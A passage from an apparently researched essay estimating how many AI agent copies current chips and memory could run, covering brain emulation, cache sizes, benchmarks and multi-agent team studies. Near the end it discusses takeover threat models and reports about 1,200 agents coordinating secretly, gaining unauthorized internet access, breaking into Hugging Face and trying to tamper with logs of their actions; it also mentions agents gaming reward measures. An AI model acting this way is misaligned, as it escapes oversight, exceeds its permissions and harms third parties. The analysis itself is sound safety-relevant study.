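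Memory is a tighter limit at the simplest levels. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 480,000 of them have about 38,000 terabytes, which would hold fewer than 800 separate brains at level 3 and about five at level 4. Carlsmith's figure doesn't include this limit because he assumes that a computer has all the memory it needs.

Storage was already a problem in 2005, when the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a model with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors. He had nowhere to store 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths, so his program regenerated the wiring at every step, and simulating one second of brain activity took 50 days.

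Simulations on larger machines have run much closer to real time. Lu and colleagues, whose work Zanichelli and colleagues review, modeled 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics chips. Their simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a living brain. The researchers inferred the wiring from brain scans that can't resolve single neurons, so the model is the size of a human brain but doesn't reproduce any particular person's wiring.

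Better software could reduce the computing power needed. Most programs update every neuron and synapse about ten thousand times per simulated second, even when nothing is happening. Updating them only when a spike arrives could cut the processing by a couple of orders of magnitude, though the reduction is smaller in dense, busy networks. On the other hand, the estimates by Zanichelli and colleagues leave out the lasting changes in synapses that store memories. Without those changes, an emulated brain couldn't remember a conversation from one day to the next, which would limit the work it could do.

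### Hanson's society of emulations

The economist Robin Hanson gives the most detailed account of what a population of emulated people might be like in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that emulation arrives before other kinds of AI can do most human jobs. In his scenario, companies scan a few hundred exceptionally productive people and make vast numbers of copies. Since a company can add a worker for the price of some hardware, competition drives wages down to roughly what it costs to run an emulation.

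Hanson argues that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range, so a thousand emulations at normal speed cost about as much as one running a thousand times faster. He expects the typical emulated worker to run at about a thousand times human speed. Managers would often run faster than their staff, and retired emulations could run slowly to save money. A busy emulation could copy itself for an afternoon's task, then let the copy end or retire.

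On these terms, and using Carlsmith's central estimate, OpenAI's computers of 2025 could have run 120,000 simulated people at normal speed, 120 at a thousand times normal speed, or 1.2 million at a tenth of it. But a slow brain would still need as much memory as a fast one, because it has as many synapses. Lu and colleagues' model didn't reach normal speed, and higher speeds make communication between chips harder. At a thousand times normal speed, a model that updates every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time has 100 nanoseconds for each update, and light travels only 30 meters in that time. The chips running one brain would have to sit close together or exchange signals less often than every update.

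Hanson's simulated workers start with human skills and personalities, so he can use ordinary economics and psychology to predict what they would do. That advantage disappears if language models take over the jobs first, and language models are much further along than brain simulation.

### From fly brains to human brains

Emulating a brain starts with a wiring diagram, which neuroscientists call a connectome. To make one, they slice a preserved brain into very thin sections, photograph each with an electron microscope, and trace every neuron from slice to slice. In September 2026, Google Research scientists and their partners published a map of the male fruit fly's entire brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. It covers about 166,000 neurons, while a human brain has some 86 billion.

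A simulated brain the size of a fly's already runs on a single graphics chip. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems demonstrated one with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, connected to a simulated body that walked, turned and groomed its antennae. But Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the model cannot form memories, because its synapses don't change with experience.

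The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue in Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 survey covers a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, around 0.2 percent of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research funder, that a whole mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million to photograph and another $7 to $21 billion to check for tracing errors. The latest AI tracing software makes about a tenth as many of the most important errors, so checking would now cost roughly as much as taking the pictures.

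The human brain is about a thousand times larger again. Researchers have imaged about one cubic millimeter of it, or 0.00007 percent, and the images took up 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes). Proofreaders spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron and had finished 104 of about 16,000 when the team released the data. At that pace, proofreading the whole brain would take 150 million people a full year. Imaging it within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

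A complete wiring map still wouldn't be enough, because it shows which neurons connect but not how strongly they affect each other or how those effects change as the brain learns. Researchers have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations. Newer models reproduce some basic behaviors, but not everything the worm does.

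To fill in the missing information, neuroscientists record neurons in living animals. The most they have recorded at once is about 80 percent of the brain, in young zebrafish. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that complete recordings of a human brain at this resolution will never be possible. They hope instead to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behavior, then apply what they learn to a map of a human brain. The size of a synapse in the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength, which is some evidence that this could work.

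Non-invasive scans avoid the problem but capture less detail. A Stanford project announced in November 2026 plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Such scans average over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so the model, which the organizers call a "digital twin" of the human brain, would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

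Data is therefore a bigger obstacle than hardware, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of Zanichelli and colleagues' findings. It suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within a decade, for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that simulating a human brain is a few decades away. AI could speed up tracing and modeling, as it has already sped up proofreading, but someone would still have to build the microscopes and do the experiments on living tissue.

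## Would memory run out before processing power?

Most of the estimates so far leave out memory, because they divide a company's processing power by the amount one worker needs. The data a running instance uses must fit in the high-bandwidth memory attached to the chips, and the processor must read much of it again for every token. A chip can run short of memory capacity or bandwidth while most of its arithmetic capacity is idle.

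### Weights and caches

A model's parameters, or weights, take up a fixed amount of memory. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion of them, which fill 500 gigabytes at four bits (half a byte) each. All the instances on a machine share the same weights, so adding instances doesn't increase the memory needed for weights.

Each instance also needs its own memory for its context, the text it has read and written so far. For every token, the model computes numbers called keys and values, which it uses when generating later tokens. It stores them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. The cache grows with every token, so an agent that has spent hours reading files uses far more memory than a chatbot that has answered one question. Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 imply about 31 kilobytes per token, or 3.1 gigabytes for an agent with 100,000 tokens of context.

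Contexts of that length are now common. vLLM (2026), the team behind a widely used program for running models, describes recorded coding sessions in which the median request contained 142,000 tokens and produced 444. More than 96 percent of the input was text the model had already processed on an earlier turn. A server that has kept the cache can skip that text, while one that has deleted the cache to free memory has to process it again. Memory and processing power can therefore partly replace each other.

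Agents that begin with the same text can also share the cache for that text. A thousand agents on one server with the same 50,000-token briefing would need only one cached copy of the briefing, plus separate cache for whatever each agent added later.

### Why more copies means slower copies

To write a token, a chip has to read the weights it will use and the agent's cache. Based on the figures in AI 2027's compute forecast, Nvidia's B200 chip can perform about 300 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte. But each weight needs only two FLOP per token, or four FLOP per byte if a weight takes up half a byte. So a chip serving a single agent would spend about 99 percent of its time waiting for memory.

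The remedy is batching: the chip reads each weight once and uses it for the next token of many agents. The caches can't be pooled in this way, because each agent has its own. So, if memory speed sets the pace,

time per token = (weights + number of agents × cache per agent) ÷ bandwidth,

where bandwidth is the number of bytes that the chips can read per second. Epoch AI applied this to Kimi K2.6 on a server of 72 linked GB200 chips, which can together read 576 terabytes per second. An agent with about 8,500 tokens of context has a cache of some 265 megabytes. With 100 such agents, each could in theory write about 1,100 tokens per second. With 10,000, each would write about 180, but the server's total output would be nearly 17 times as high. Providers therefore make their machines cheap to run by filling them with agents, and each agent slows down as a result.

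Real servers are slower than this. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5 and found that the chips reached only about 30 percent of their rated bandwidth and that each step took an extra 5 milliseconds. Speculative decoding makes up much of the loss. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which can triple the speed as long as memory is the limiting factor.

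When a model reads a prompt, it can process all the tokens at once, unlike when it writes a reply. The chip therefore uses each weight it fetches in many calculations, and the speed of its arithmetic becomes the limit. Epoch AI's estimate of how much text the world's chips could write fell fortyfold from short requests to long agent sessions, partly because it assumed that the model would read each prompt from scratch. Agents that reuse their caches should be able to write more than that estimate suggests.

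### How many agents fit on one server

A current 72-chip server, the GB300 NVL72, has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory per chip, or 20.7 terabytes in total. The maximum number of agents it could hold is the memory left after storing the model's weights, divided by the size of one agent's cache.

The table does this for Kimi K2.6 and for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, gives the model's layer count and cache format. About half of the 61 layers keep one entry of around 640 bytes for every four tokens, and the others keep a slightly smaller entry for every 128 tokens. In total, the cache takes up roughly 5 kilobytes per token.

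| | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.5 terabytes | 0.9 terabytes |
| Memory left for caches | 20.2 terabytes | 19.8 terabytes |
| Cache per token | 31 kilobytes | 5 kilobytes |
| Agents with 30,000 tokens of context | 22,000 | 130,000 |
| Agents with 100,000 tokens of context | 6,500 | 40,000 |

A server with its memory full of Kimi K2.6 agents would be slow. It would have to read all of that memory for every round of tokens, which takes 36 milliseconds at 576 terabytes per second and limits each agent to 28 tokens per second. The limit is the same for short and long contexts because the memory is full in both cases. At 30 percent of the rated bandwidth, the speed would fall to 8 tokens per second, and speculative decoding would bring it back to about 25. To keep every agent at 35 tokens per second, the server could run only about two thirds as many agents, which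 is 14,000 with short contexts or 4,300 with long ones.

DeepSeek V4 Pro reads only part of its cache for each token, so processing power can become the tighter limit. The model uses 49 billion parameters per token, so generating one token for each of 130,000 agents takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the chips achieve 65 percent of their rated speed. At that rate, the calculation takes around 55 milliseconds, which gives each agent 18 tokens per second. With 30,000-token contexts, a server running this model would become unacceptably slow for lack of processing power before its memory was full.

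These figures are upper limits, because working software needs more memory. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), published for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports tests in which eight B300 chips held about 43 million tokens of DeepSeek V4 Pro's cache. After subtracting the memory used by the weights, that works out to around 33 kilobytes per token, more than six times the calculated figure. Part of the difference is probably due to the uncompressed entries the model also keeps for the most recent text, which the software saves at many points so that later turns can resume from them. At 33 kilobytes per token, the 72-chip server would hold about 20,000 agents with short contexts or 6,000 with long ones.

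### The AgentPerf results

The figures of 57.5 agents on a GB300 and 1.4 on an H200 come from AA-AgentPerf, a test that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced in June 2026. The test replays recorded sessions of agents fixing problems in public code repositories, adding simultaneous agents until the server responds too slowly. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) covers DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia and AMD chips. Requests ranged from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean of 27,000. In Nvidia's published results, three quarters of requests had to run at at least 30 tokens per second, and 95 percent had to start producing text within 10 seconds.

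At 57.5 agents per chip, a 72-chip server runs about 4,100, far fewer than the 20,000 that should fit in its memory even with the less compact caches. At the mean request length, each GB300 was holding about 1.6 million tokens, while the B300s in Quilici and colleagues' tests, which have the same amount of memory, held over 5 million each. The speed requirement evidently limited the number of agents before the memory was full. Better software could raise that number, since Artificial Analysis was seeing improved settings for this model almost daily.

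Memory explains more of the H200's poor result. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights would fill about four fifths of the 1.1 terabytes in a typical server of eight H200s, but one copy takes up only about 4 percent of the memory in the 72-chip GB300 server. That helps explain how a GB300 ran 41 times as many agents as an H200, even though it has only about twice the memory and less than twice the bandwidth. Quilici and colleagues also blame a lack of high-bandwidth memory for the H200's trouble with large numbers of agents. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because Nvidia supplied the settings for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis worked out the H200's itself and warned that the H200 might have more room for improvement.

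Longer tasks and larger models sharply reduce the number of agents each chip can run. In the sessions with a median input of 142,000 tokens, vLLM ran 256 agents on 12 GB300s using DeepSeek V4 Pro, or 21 per chip, each writing about 58 tokens per second. With Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 16 GB300s ran only 48 agents at a similar speed, or three per chip. Quilici and colleagues put Kimi K3 in the same size range as Anthropic's largest models, so three agents per chip may be a better estimate for the best systems than 57.5.

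### AI 2027's copies and speeds

AI 2027's compute forecast, published in April 2025, used memory to predict both the number of AI researchers and their speed. It was based on a hypothetical specialized chip for 2027 with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes per second, close to what a whole 72-chip GB300 server has today. The model would have 10 trillion parameters and take up 5 terabytes. With 11 terabytes set aside for caches and an average context of 20,000 tokens, one chip could run 440 copies, and a thousand chips could run 440,000. Generating one token for every copy on a chip would require reading 16 terabytes, so each copy would write 45 tokens per second.

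The same thousand chips could instead run far fewer copies much faster. If each group of ten chips shared one set of weights and served only ten copies, the chips would run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but together they would produce only about a fifteenth as much as the 440,000 slower copies. AI 2027 forecast that the leading company would choose something in between, with 4,000 chips running 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second in early 2027. Its table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second for the end of that year, although its summary gives a million copies.

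Some of these assumptions already look dated. The forecast implies a cache of about 1.25 megabytes per token, which is 40 times what Kimi K2.6 uses and 250 times the calculated figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also assumes much shorter contexts than coding agents now have. These errors partly cancel, but the forecast still allows 25 gigabytes of cache per copy, whereas a DeepSeek V4 Pro agent with 142,000 tokens of context uses about 5 gigabytes in practice. A model with 10 trillion parameters would probably need a larger cache than these smaller models, so the forecast may have been less pessimistic than it appears.

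Its 4,000 chips were not an extravagant hardware assumption. Matching their bandwidth would take about 360,000 GB300s, roughly a quarter of the number Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

### The memory shortage

Memory also limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, as Li and Bye assumed. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced processor manufacturing capacity. They could in principle take over manufacturing capacity now used for phone and laptop processors, but hardly any high-bandwidth memory was left.

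Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 to 63 percent between early 2024 and late 2025. The processors themselves accounted for only 13 or 14 percent.

Even so, the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has been growing about 4.1-fold a year, faster than their processing power at 3.4-fold. Chip designers are putting more and faster memory on each chip, so memory is slowly gaining on processing power. Nvidia's next 72-chip server, the Vera Rubin NVL72, delivers up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as the GB300 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result.

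### Shrinking the cache

Software has reduced the need for memory much faster than factories have added it. DeepSeek's first model used about 390 kilobytes of cache per token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the company's V4.1 Flash model, released in September 2026, uses 890 bytes. For an agent with 100,000 tokens of context, that shrinks the main cache from 39 gigabytes to 89 megabytes.

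Three changes account for most of the recent savings. The model merges the entries for several neighboring tokens into one. Several layers share the same entries instead of each keeping its own. The model also stores most of the numbers in four bits, and DeepSeek trained it to work at that precision so that it would lose little accuracy. Some other models, such as Qwen3.5, have layers whose memory stays the same size however long the context gets.

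With sparse attention, the model scores the entries in its cache for each new token and reads only the few hundred or thousand that seem most relevant. This saves a great deal of bandwidth and arithmetic. For the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the arithmetic for each new token rises by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. Sparse attention saves little storage, however, because the model may need any of the other entries later.

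An agent doesn't need its cache beside the processor while it waits for a program to finish, so the server can also move the cache to cheaper ordinary memory or a solid-state drive and fetch it back later. In one test with DeepSeek's V4 model, moving caches to ordinary memory raised output by about 82 percent compared with deleting and recomputing them.

But fetching takes time, and a server that does it constantly gets much slower. Eight B200s running 196 agents had to fetch nearly 20 percent of the text they reused from ordinary memory, while eight B300s, with 50 percent more memory, ran 384 agents and fetched just over 1 percent. On H200s the delays became unreasonable as the number of agents rose. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *CONCUR* that output can collapse well before memory is full, because long-running agents keep accumulating context and crowd out one another's caches.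 Their solution is to limit how many agents the server runs at once.

Even with these savings, capable agents still take up memory. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still trails much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge, the tasks that matter most for AI research. Developers can also use the saved memory for longer contexts or larger models. A GB300 could run only three agents with Kimi K3, one of the leading open models of 2026.

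### Chips for 200,000 agents

Yudkowsky and Soares's small civilization had about 200,000 instances. At AgentPerf's rate, that many agents would need about 3,500 GB300 chips. With the longer contexts in vLLM's tests, they would need about 9,400 chips if they ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro and 67,000 if they ran on Kimi K3. Even 67,000 is less than 5 percent of the 1.5 million GB300s Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, and a leading company could afford that many.

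Memory therefore doesn't prevent a population of this size, even with large models and long tasks. It mainly determines how fast the agents run and what they cost, because a company that wants faster agents has to put fewer of them on each chip. Memory could also limit the number of agents in populations of hundreds of millions. Running 171 million top-tier agents, Li and Bye's upper estimate, would use all the memory shipments they projected. A larger population would need smaller caches, more efficient models or more memory factories.

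## Would many fast copies amount to a civilization?

A leading company can already afford enough chips to run as many AI workers as a city has people. But the number of workers doesn't show whether they know different things, divide up the work and catch each other's mistakes, as the people of a city do.

### What copies have and what they lack

Copies have some advantages over any human workforce besides needing no schooling. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell points out that new instances can start with the same weights and context, and can share code and experiment logs. He adds that they presumably won't quit to start a competitor. They also don't sleep, and they can think much faster than a person can. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that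 agents have broader knowledge than any person, but that they sometimes make things up or game the measures used to reward them.

Above all, the copies lack variety, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell writes that even if every instance of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

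A standard result in statistics gives some idea of the cost. Suppose *n* advisers each estimate a quantity, their errors are typically the same size, and the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of ρ. Averaging all their answers is then only as accurate as averaging the answers of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent advisers.

If the copies' judgments have a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent advisers, and adding more copies would not raise that number. This limit matters most for judgments that nobody can check. If there is a reliable way to recognize a right answer, a million attempts can be very useful as long as they aren't all identical.

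Shared inputs make the problem worse. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents sent requests to services that could complete at most eight of them. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in other groups each agent saw a different one. In two of the models tested, agents picked each service about equally often under both conditions, but the groups with different numbers used much more of the capacity. Agents that saw the same number presumably tended to crowd onto the same service.

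Trammell thinks the lack of variety among copies can be fixed, because developers can alter neural networks far more easily than anyone can alter a brain. He expects AI teams to eventually be more diverse than human teams.

Copies also have little experience of their own. An instance holds what it learns on the job in its context and loses it when the session ends unless it writes it down, so a thousand agents that each work for a year don't automatically acquire a thousand years of experience.

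### Why a million workers don't do a million times the work

Some steps in a project have to wait for others. The computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out what this implies for machines with many processors, and Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies his formula to science. If a fraction *f* of the work can go *S* times faster, the whole project goes

1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*) times faster.

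Suppose a project would take one worker 100 days, and 95 days of the work can be split among any number of workers, while the other 5 days consist of steps that must be done in order. A thousand workers would finish in 5 days and about 2 hours. A million would finish in 5 days and about 8 seconds. Both teams are roughly 20 times as fast as the single worker, and the extra 999,000 workers save only about two hours.

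Faster workers can sometimes shorten a task when adding more workers can't. If the 5 days are all thinking, an agent running at 50 times human speed finishes in less than two and a half hours, but if they are spent waiting for an experiment to finish, it saves almost no time.

Amdahl's formula assumes that the project stays the same size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts it with Gustafson's law, which assumes that people use extra processors to take on bigger problems. A million AI clerks could handle a million times as many insurance claims as one clerk, because no claim depends on another. Research is harder to expand this way because later projects build on the results of earlier ones.

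Workers also have to keep each other informed. Under Brooks's law, which the same paper cites, communication overhead grows with the square of the team's size. Ten workers form 45 pairs, and a million form about 500 billion. Organizations limit this by having workers report to managers instead of to everybody, but then a manager has to understand what all of those workers are doing.

### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

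Duplicated effort is a particular problem in research. A bakery can double its output by doubling its ovens, bakers and flour, but if a laboratory doubles its staff and both halves write the same paper, the second copy is worthless. Chan and colleagues list duplication among the reasons why extra AI researchers might add less and less.

Trammell builds this into an economic theory in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, a paper he released in July 2026. Most models of automated research assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. He thinks this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let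 them test many ideas at once. Trammell calls tools like this "parallelization technology", and includes software that coordinates teams of agents. In his model,

useful research effort = the smaller of (effort available, effort that current technology can put to use at once).

In the past, he thinks, researchers were usually scarce enough that the second quantity didn't matter much. With millions of AI researchers, it might.

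The effect on an intelligence explosion depends on how fast this ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual forecasts are unaffected. If it rises more slowly than the workforce, but still faster than the technology the researchers are trying to improve, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation might raise the growth rate, but growth wouldn't keep accelerating, so there would be no explosion.

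A company couldn't get past the ceiling by running every possible experiment at once, because there are too many. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions. Each training run also contains long sequences of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before, and adding chips doesn't shorten those sequences.

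The theory gives good reason to expect a ceiling, but nobody knows how high it is. Trammell expects the ceiling to jump when machines replace human researchers, because machines are easier to coordinate. If it allowed ten million researchers to work productively, it wouldn't hold back a population of 200,000. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time.

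### Large teams at work

Nobody seems to have published that experiment yet, but companies have put large teams to work on mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, and the new work rewrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

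In 11 days, dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean code, with 29,500 intermediate theorems, using about 6 billion output tokens. At METR's rates, that many tokens would correspond to 750 to 7,500 days of human work, or about 3 to 30 years for one person.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform, describes its structure as a unified tree of mathematical statements. Agents could use the tree to see what others had proved and decide what to attempt next. People occasionally suggested priorities but wrote none of the mathematics.

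The agents also caught some of one another's mistakes. Although they were copies of the same model, they had different contexts and could evidently notice different things. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which exposed several false ones early. On the third day, one agent dropped a planned proof after another pointed out that it depended on a false claim.

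Two months later, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast. They worked without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. One agent led and the other 999 helped, sharing notes through an ordinary database. The speedup can't be credited to the number of agents alone, because they also ran on a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier project (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*).

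This team used a third as many output tokens, an average of about 2 million per agent, or 19 per second each. A single instance can write considerably faster, so the agents probably spent much of their time waiting for Lean, for each other or for new work.

Another computer-checked proof covers the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a large family of mathematical symmetries. Around 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that Axiom staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work turned up 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, including a problem in a published argument that required a different route. People did more of the organizing in this project. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors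 in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and publish the blueprint they gave the agents at the start.

Both projects began with proofs people had already found, but teams of agents can also produce new mathematics. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents took 88 hours, plus 17 more to put the proof into Lean, according to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*.

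Proofs suit large teams unusually well. They split into precisely worded statements, and an agent can use a statement without reading its proof. Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step, so one agent's bad proof doesn't spoil the work of others, and blind spots that all the copies share do less harm. Some software has similar advantages. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a chip can run. The agents could test it on existing programs, and it eventually compiled the core of the Linux operating system.

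The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics itself from Claude's proof. AI research suits a large team less well than checking a known proof does. Researchers can measure whether a new training method works, but each test takes time and computing power, and no program can reliably identify which methods are worth testing.

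### Teams that did worse than one agent

Agents often do badly when nobody has organized the work so carefully. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

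The teams' programs missed more patients than a single agent's did. The gap in the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models, about 35 points for two others, and at most 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A developer therefore can't predict how well a team will behave from how capable the model is or how the team behaved on another task.

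Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix the harm when they saw it. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. The same behavior explained much less of the gap on the news task.

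Group chats and peer review among agents didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file, and have the manager write a safety document for all the agents.

This experiment measured priorities more than ability. The teams' programs cost less because they treated fewer patients. Srinivasan and colleagues build on earlier work in which teams were more effective than individual agents but less aligned with what their developers wanted.

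*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found that teams can also get less done. It tested 77 scenarios in which several users share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In some runs, each user had a separate agent that could message the others. In other runs, a single coordinator served everyone. The table shows average results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

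| Task | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merging code before a deadline | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Booking urgent clinic patients | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

On the computing budget, larger teams often did less. When teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent, or from two or three active agents per team to one or two. Messaging could also hurt performance. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could share only the calendar and patient notes (81 percent) than when they could also message each other (about 70 percent).

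The agents in this study represented users with competing requests, so copies that a company assigns to one project may cooperate better. The failures were also easy to fix. Three extra instructions, including one to book a patient before ending the call, raised the Opus 5 clinic teams' success rate from 71 to 95 percent, well above the coordinator's. The budget teams did better with a leader told to put the most valuable jobs first, and those with 4 or 8 users also beat the coordinator.

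Communication can help agents a lot on some tasks. The newsletter The Agentic Engineer (2026) reports that 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 software vulnerabilities, while isolated agents found 21. Developers may also get better at making agents cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would train models for teamwork instead of relying on elaborate prompts.

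James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued in *Science* in March 2026 that intelligence grows through social organization, and that the next intelligence explosion will look more like a growing city than a single enormous mind. The clinic results fit this view, since the same agents did far better with different instructions about how to work. But organization isn't the only thing that matters. The second Fermat team managed without the specialized platform that the first had needed, perhaps because its model was better, though its head start also helped. Even if growth depends on organization, it needn't be slow, because a company can rewrite the instructions for a thousand agents in an afternoon, whereas human institutions can take generations to develop.

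### Does the danger depend on numbers?

In the Cold Takes essay that estimated several hundred million copies, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity through their numbers, without being any smarter than people. If hundreds of millions of AIs with human-level skills wanted to take control, people would face something like a hostile nation. The AIs could make money, recruit human helpers, and establish themselves on computers that their opponents couldn't easily reach or shut down.

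To take over, the copies would have to want the same thing and work together. Because they are so alike, if one copy would join a takeover, most of the others probably would too. The team studies give some reason to doubt that the copies could work together, since agents that can't share a computing budget would have trouble running a secret worldwide campaign. But the AIs Karnofsky describes would be as good as people at organizing other workers, and today's failures often disappear with better instructions.

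Yudkowsky and Soares don't think an AI would need to become a civilization to be dangerous. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that a sufficiently capable AI could rely on human infrastructure until it had something better. It could run on existing computers, take over industrial machines, and use existing robots to build better robot factories or existing DNA laboratories to develop its own biotechnology. They compare this with humanity's rise from the savannah to a technological civilization, and point out that a superintelligence would start with everything people have already built.

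They also argue that even if a takeover required a million instances, this would not delay it much, because there would probably be that many soon after AI became capable enough to use them. The population estimates support this argument, since a company that can already run so many instances probably wouldn't have to wait to run enough copies of a more dangerous model.

The claim about infrastructure is harder to assess because it depends on abilities that no existing system has shown. Until an AI could keep power stations and chip factories running, it would need people to do so, and they could refuse if they realized what was happening. Karnofsky's AIs would have the same problem, though their large numbers would help them run more of the economy themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares instead expect greater intelligence to provide ways around the problem. The number of copies matters most for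 AIs of roughly human ability, because a million much weaker systems might be unable to plan a takeover and a much more capable system might need only a few copies.

Agents have already organized themselves against their developer's wishes on a small scale. OpenAI had assigned roughly 1,200 agents to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues report that the agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorized internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. It is unclear how much their numbers helped, since a few capable agents might have managed the break-in alone.

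## Can better software alone keep the growth going?

When AI researchers halve the computation each of them needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. A population of 200,000 would become 400,000, and another halving would make it 800,000.

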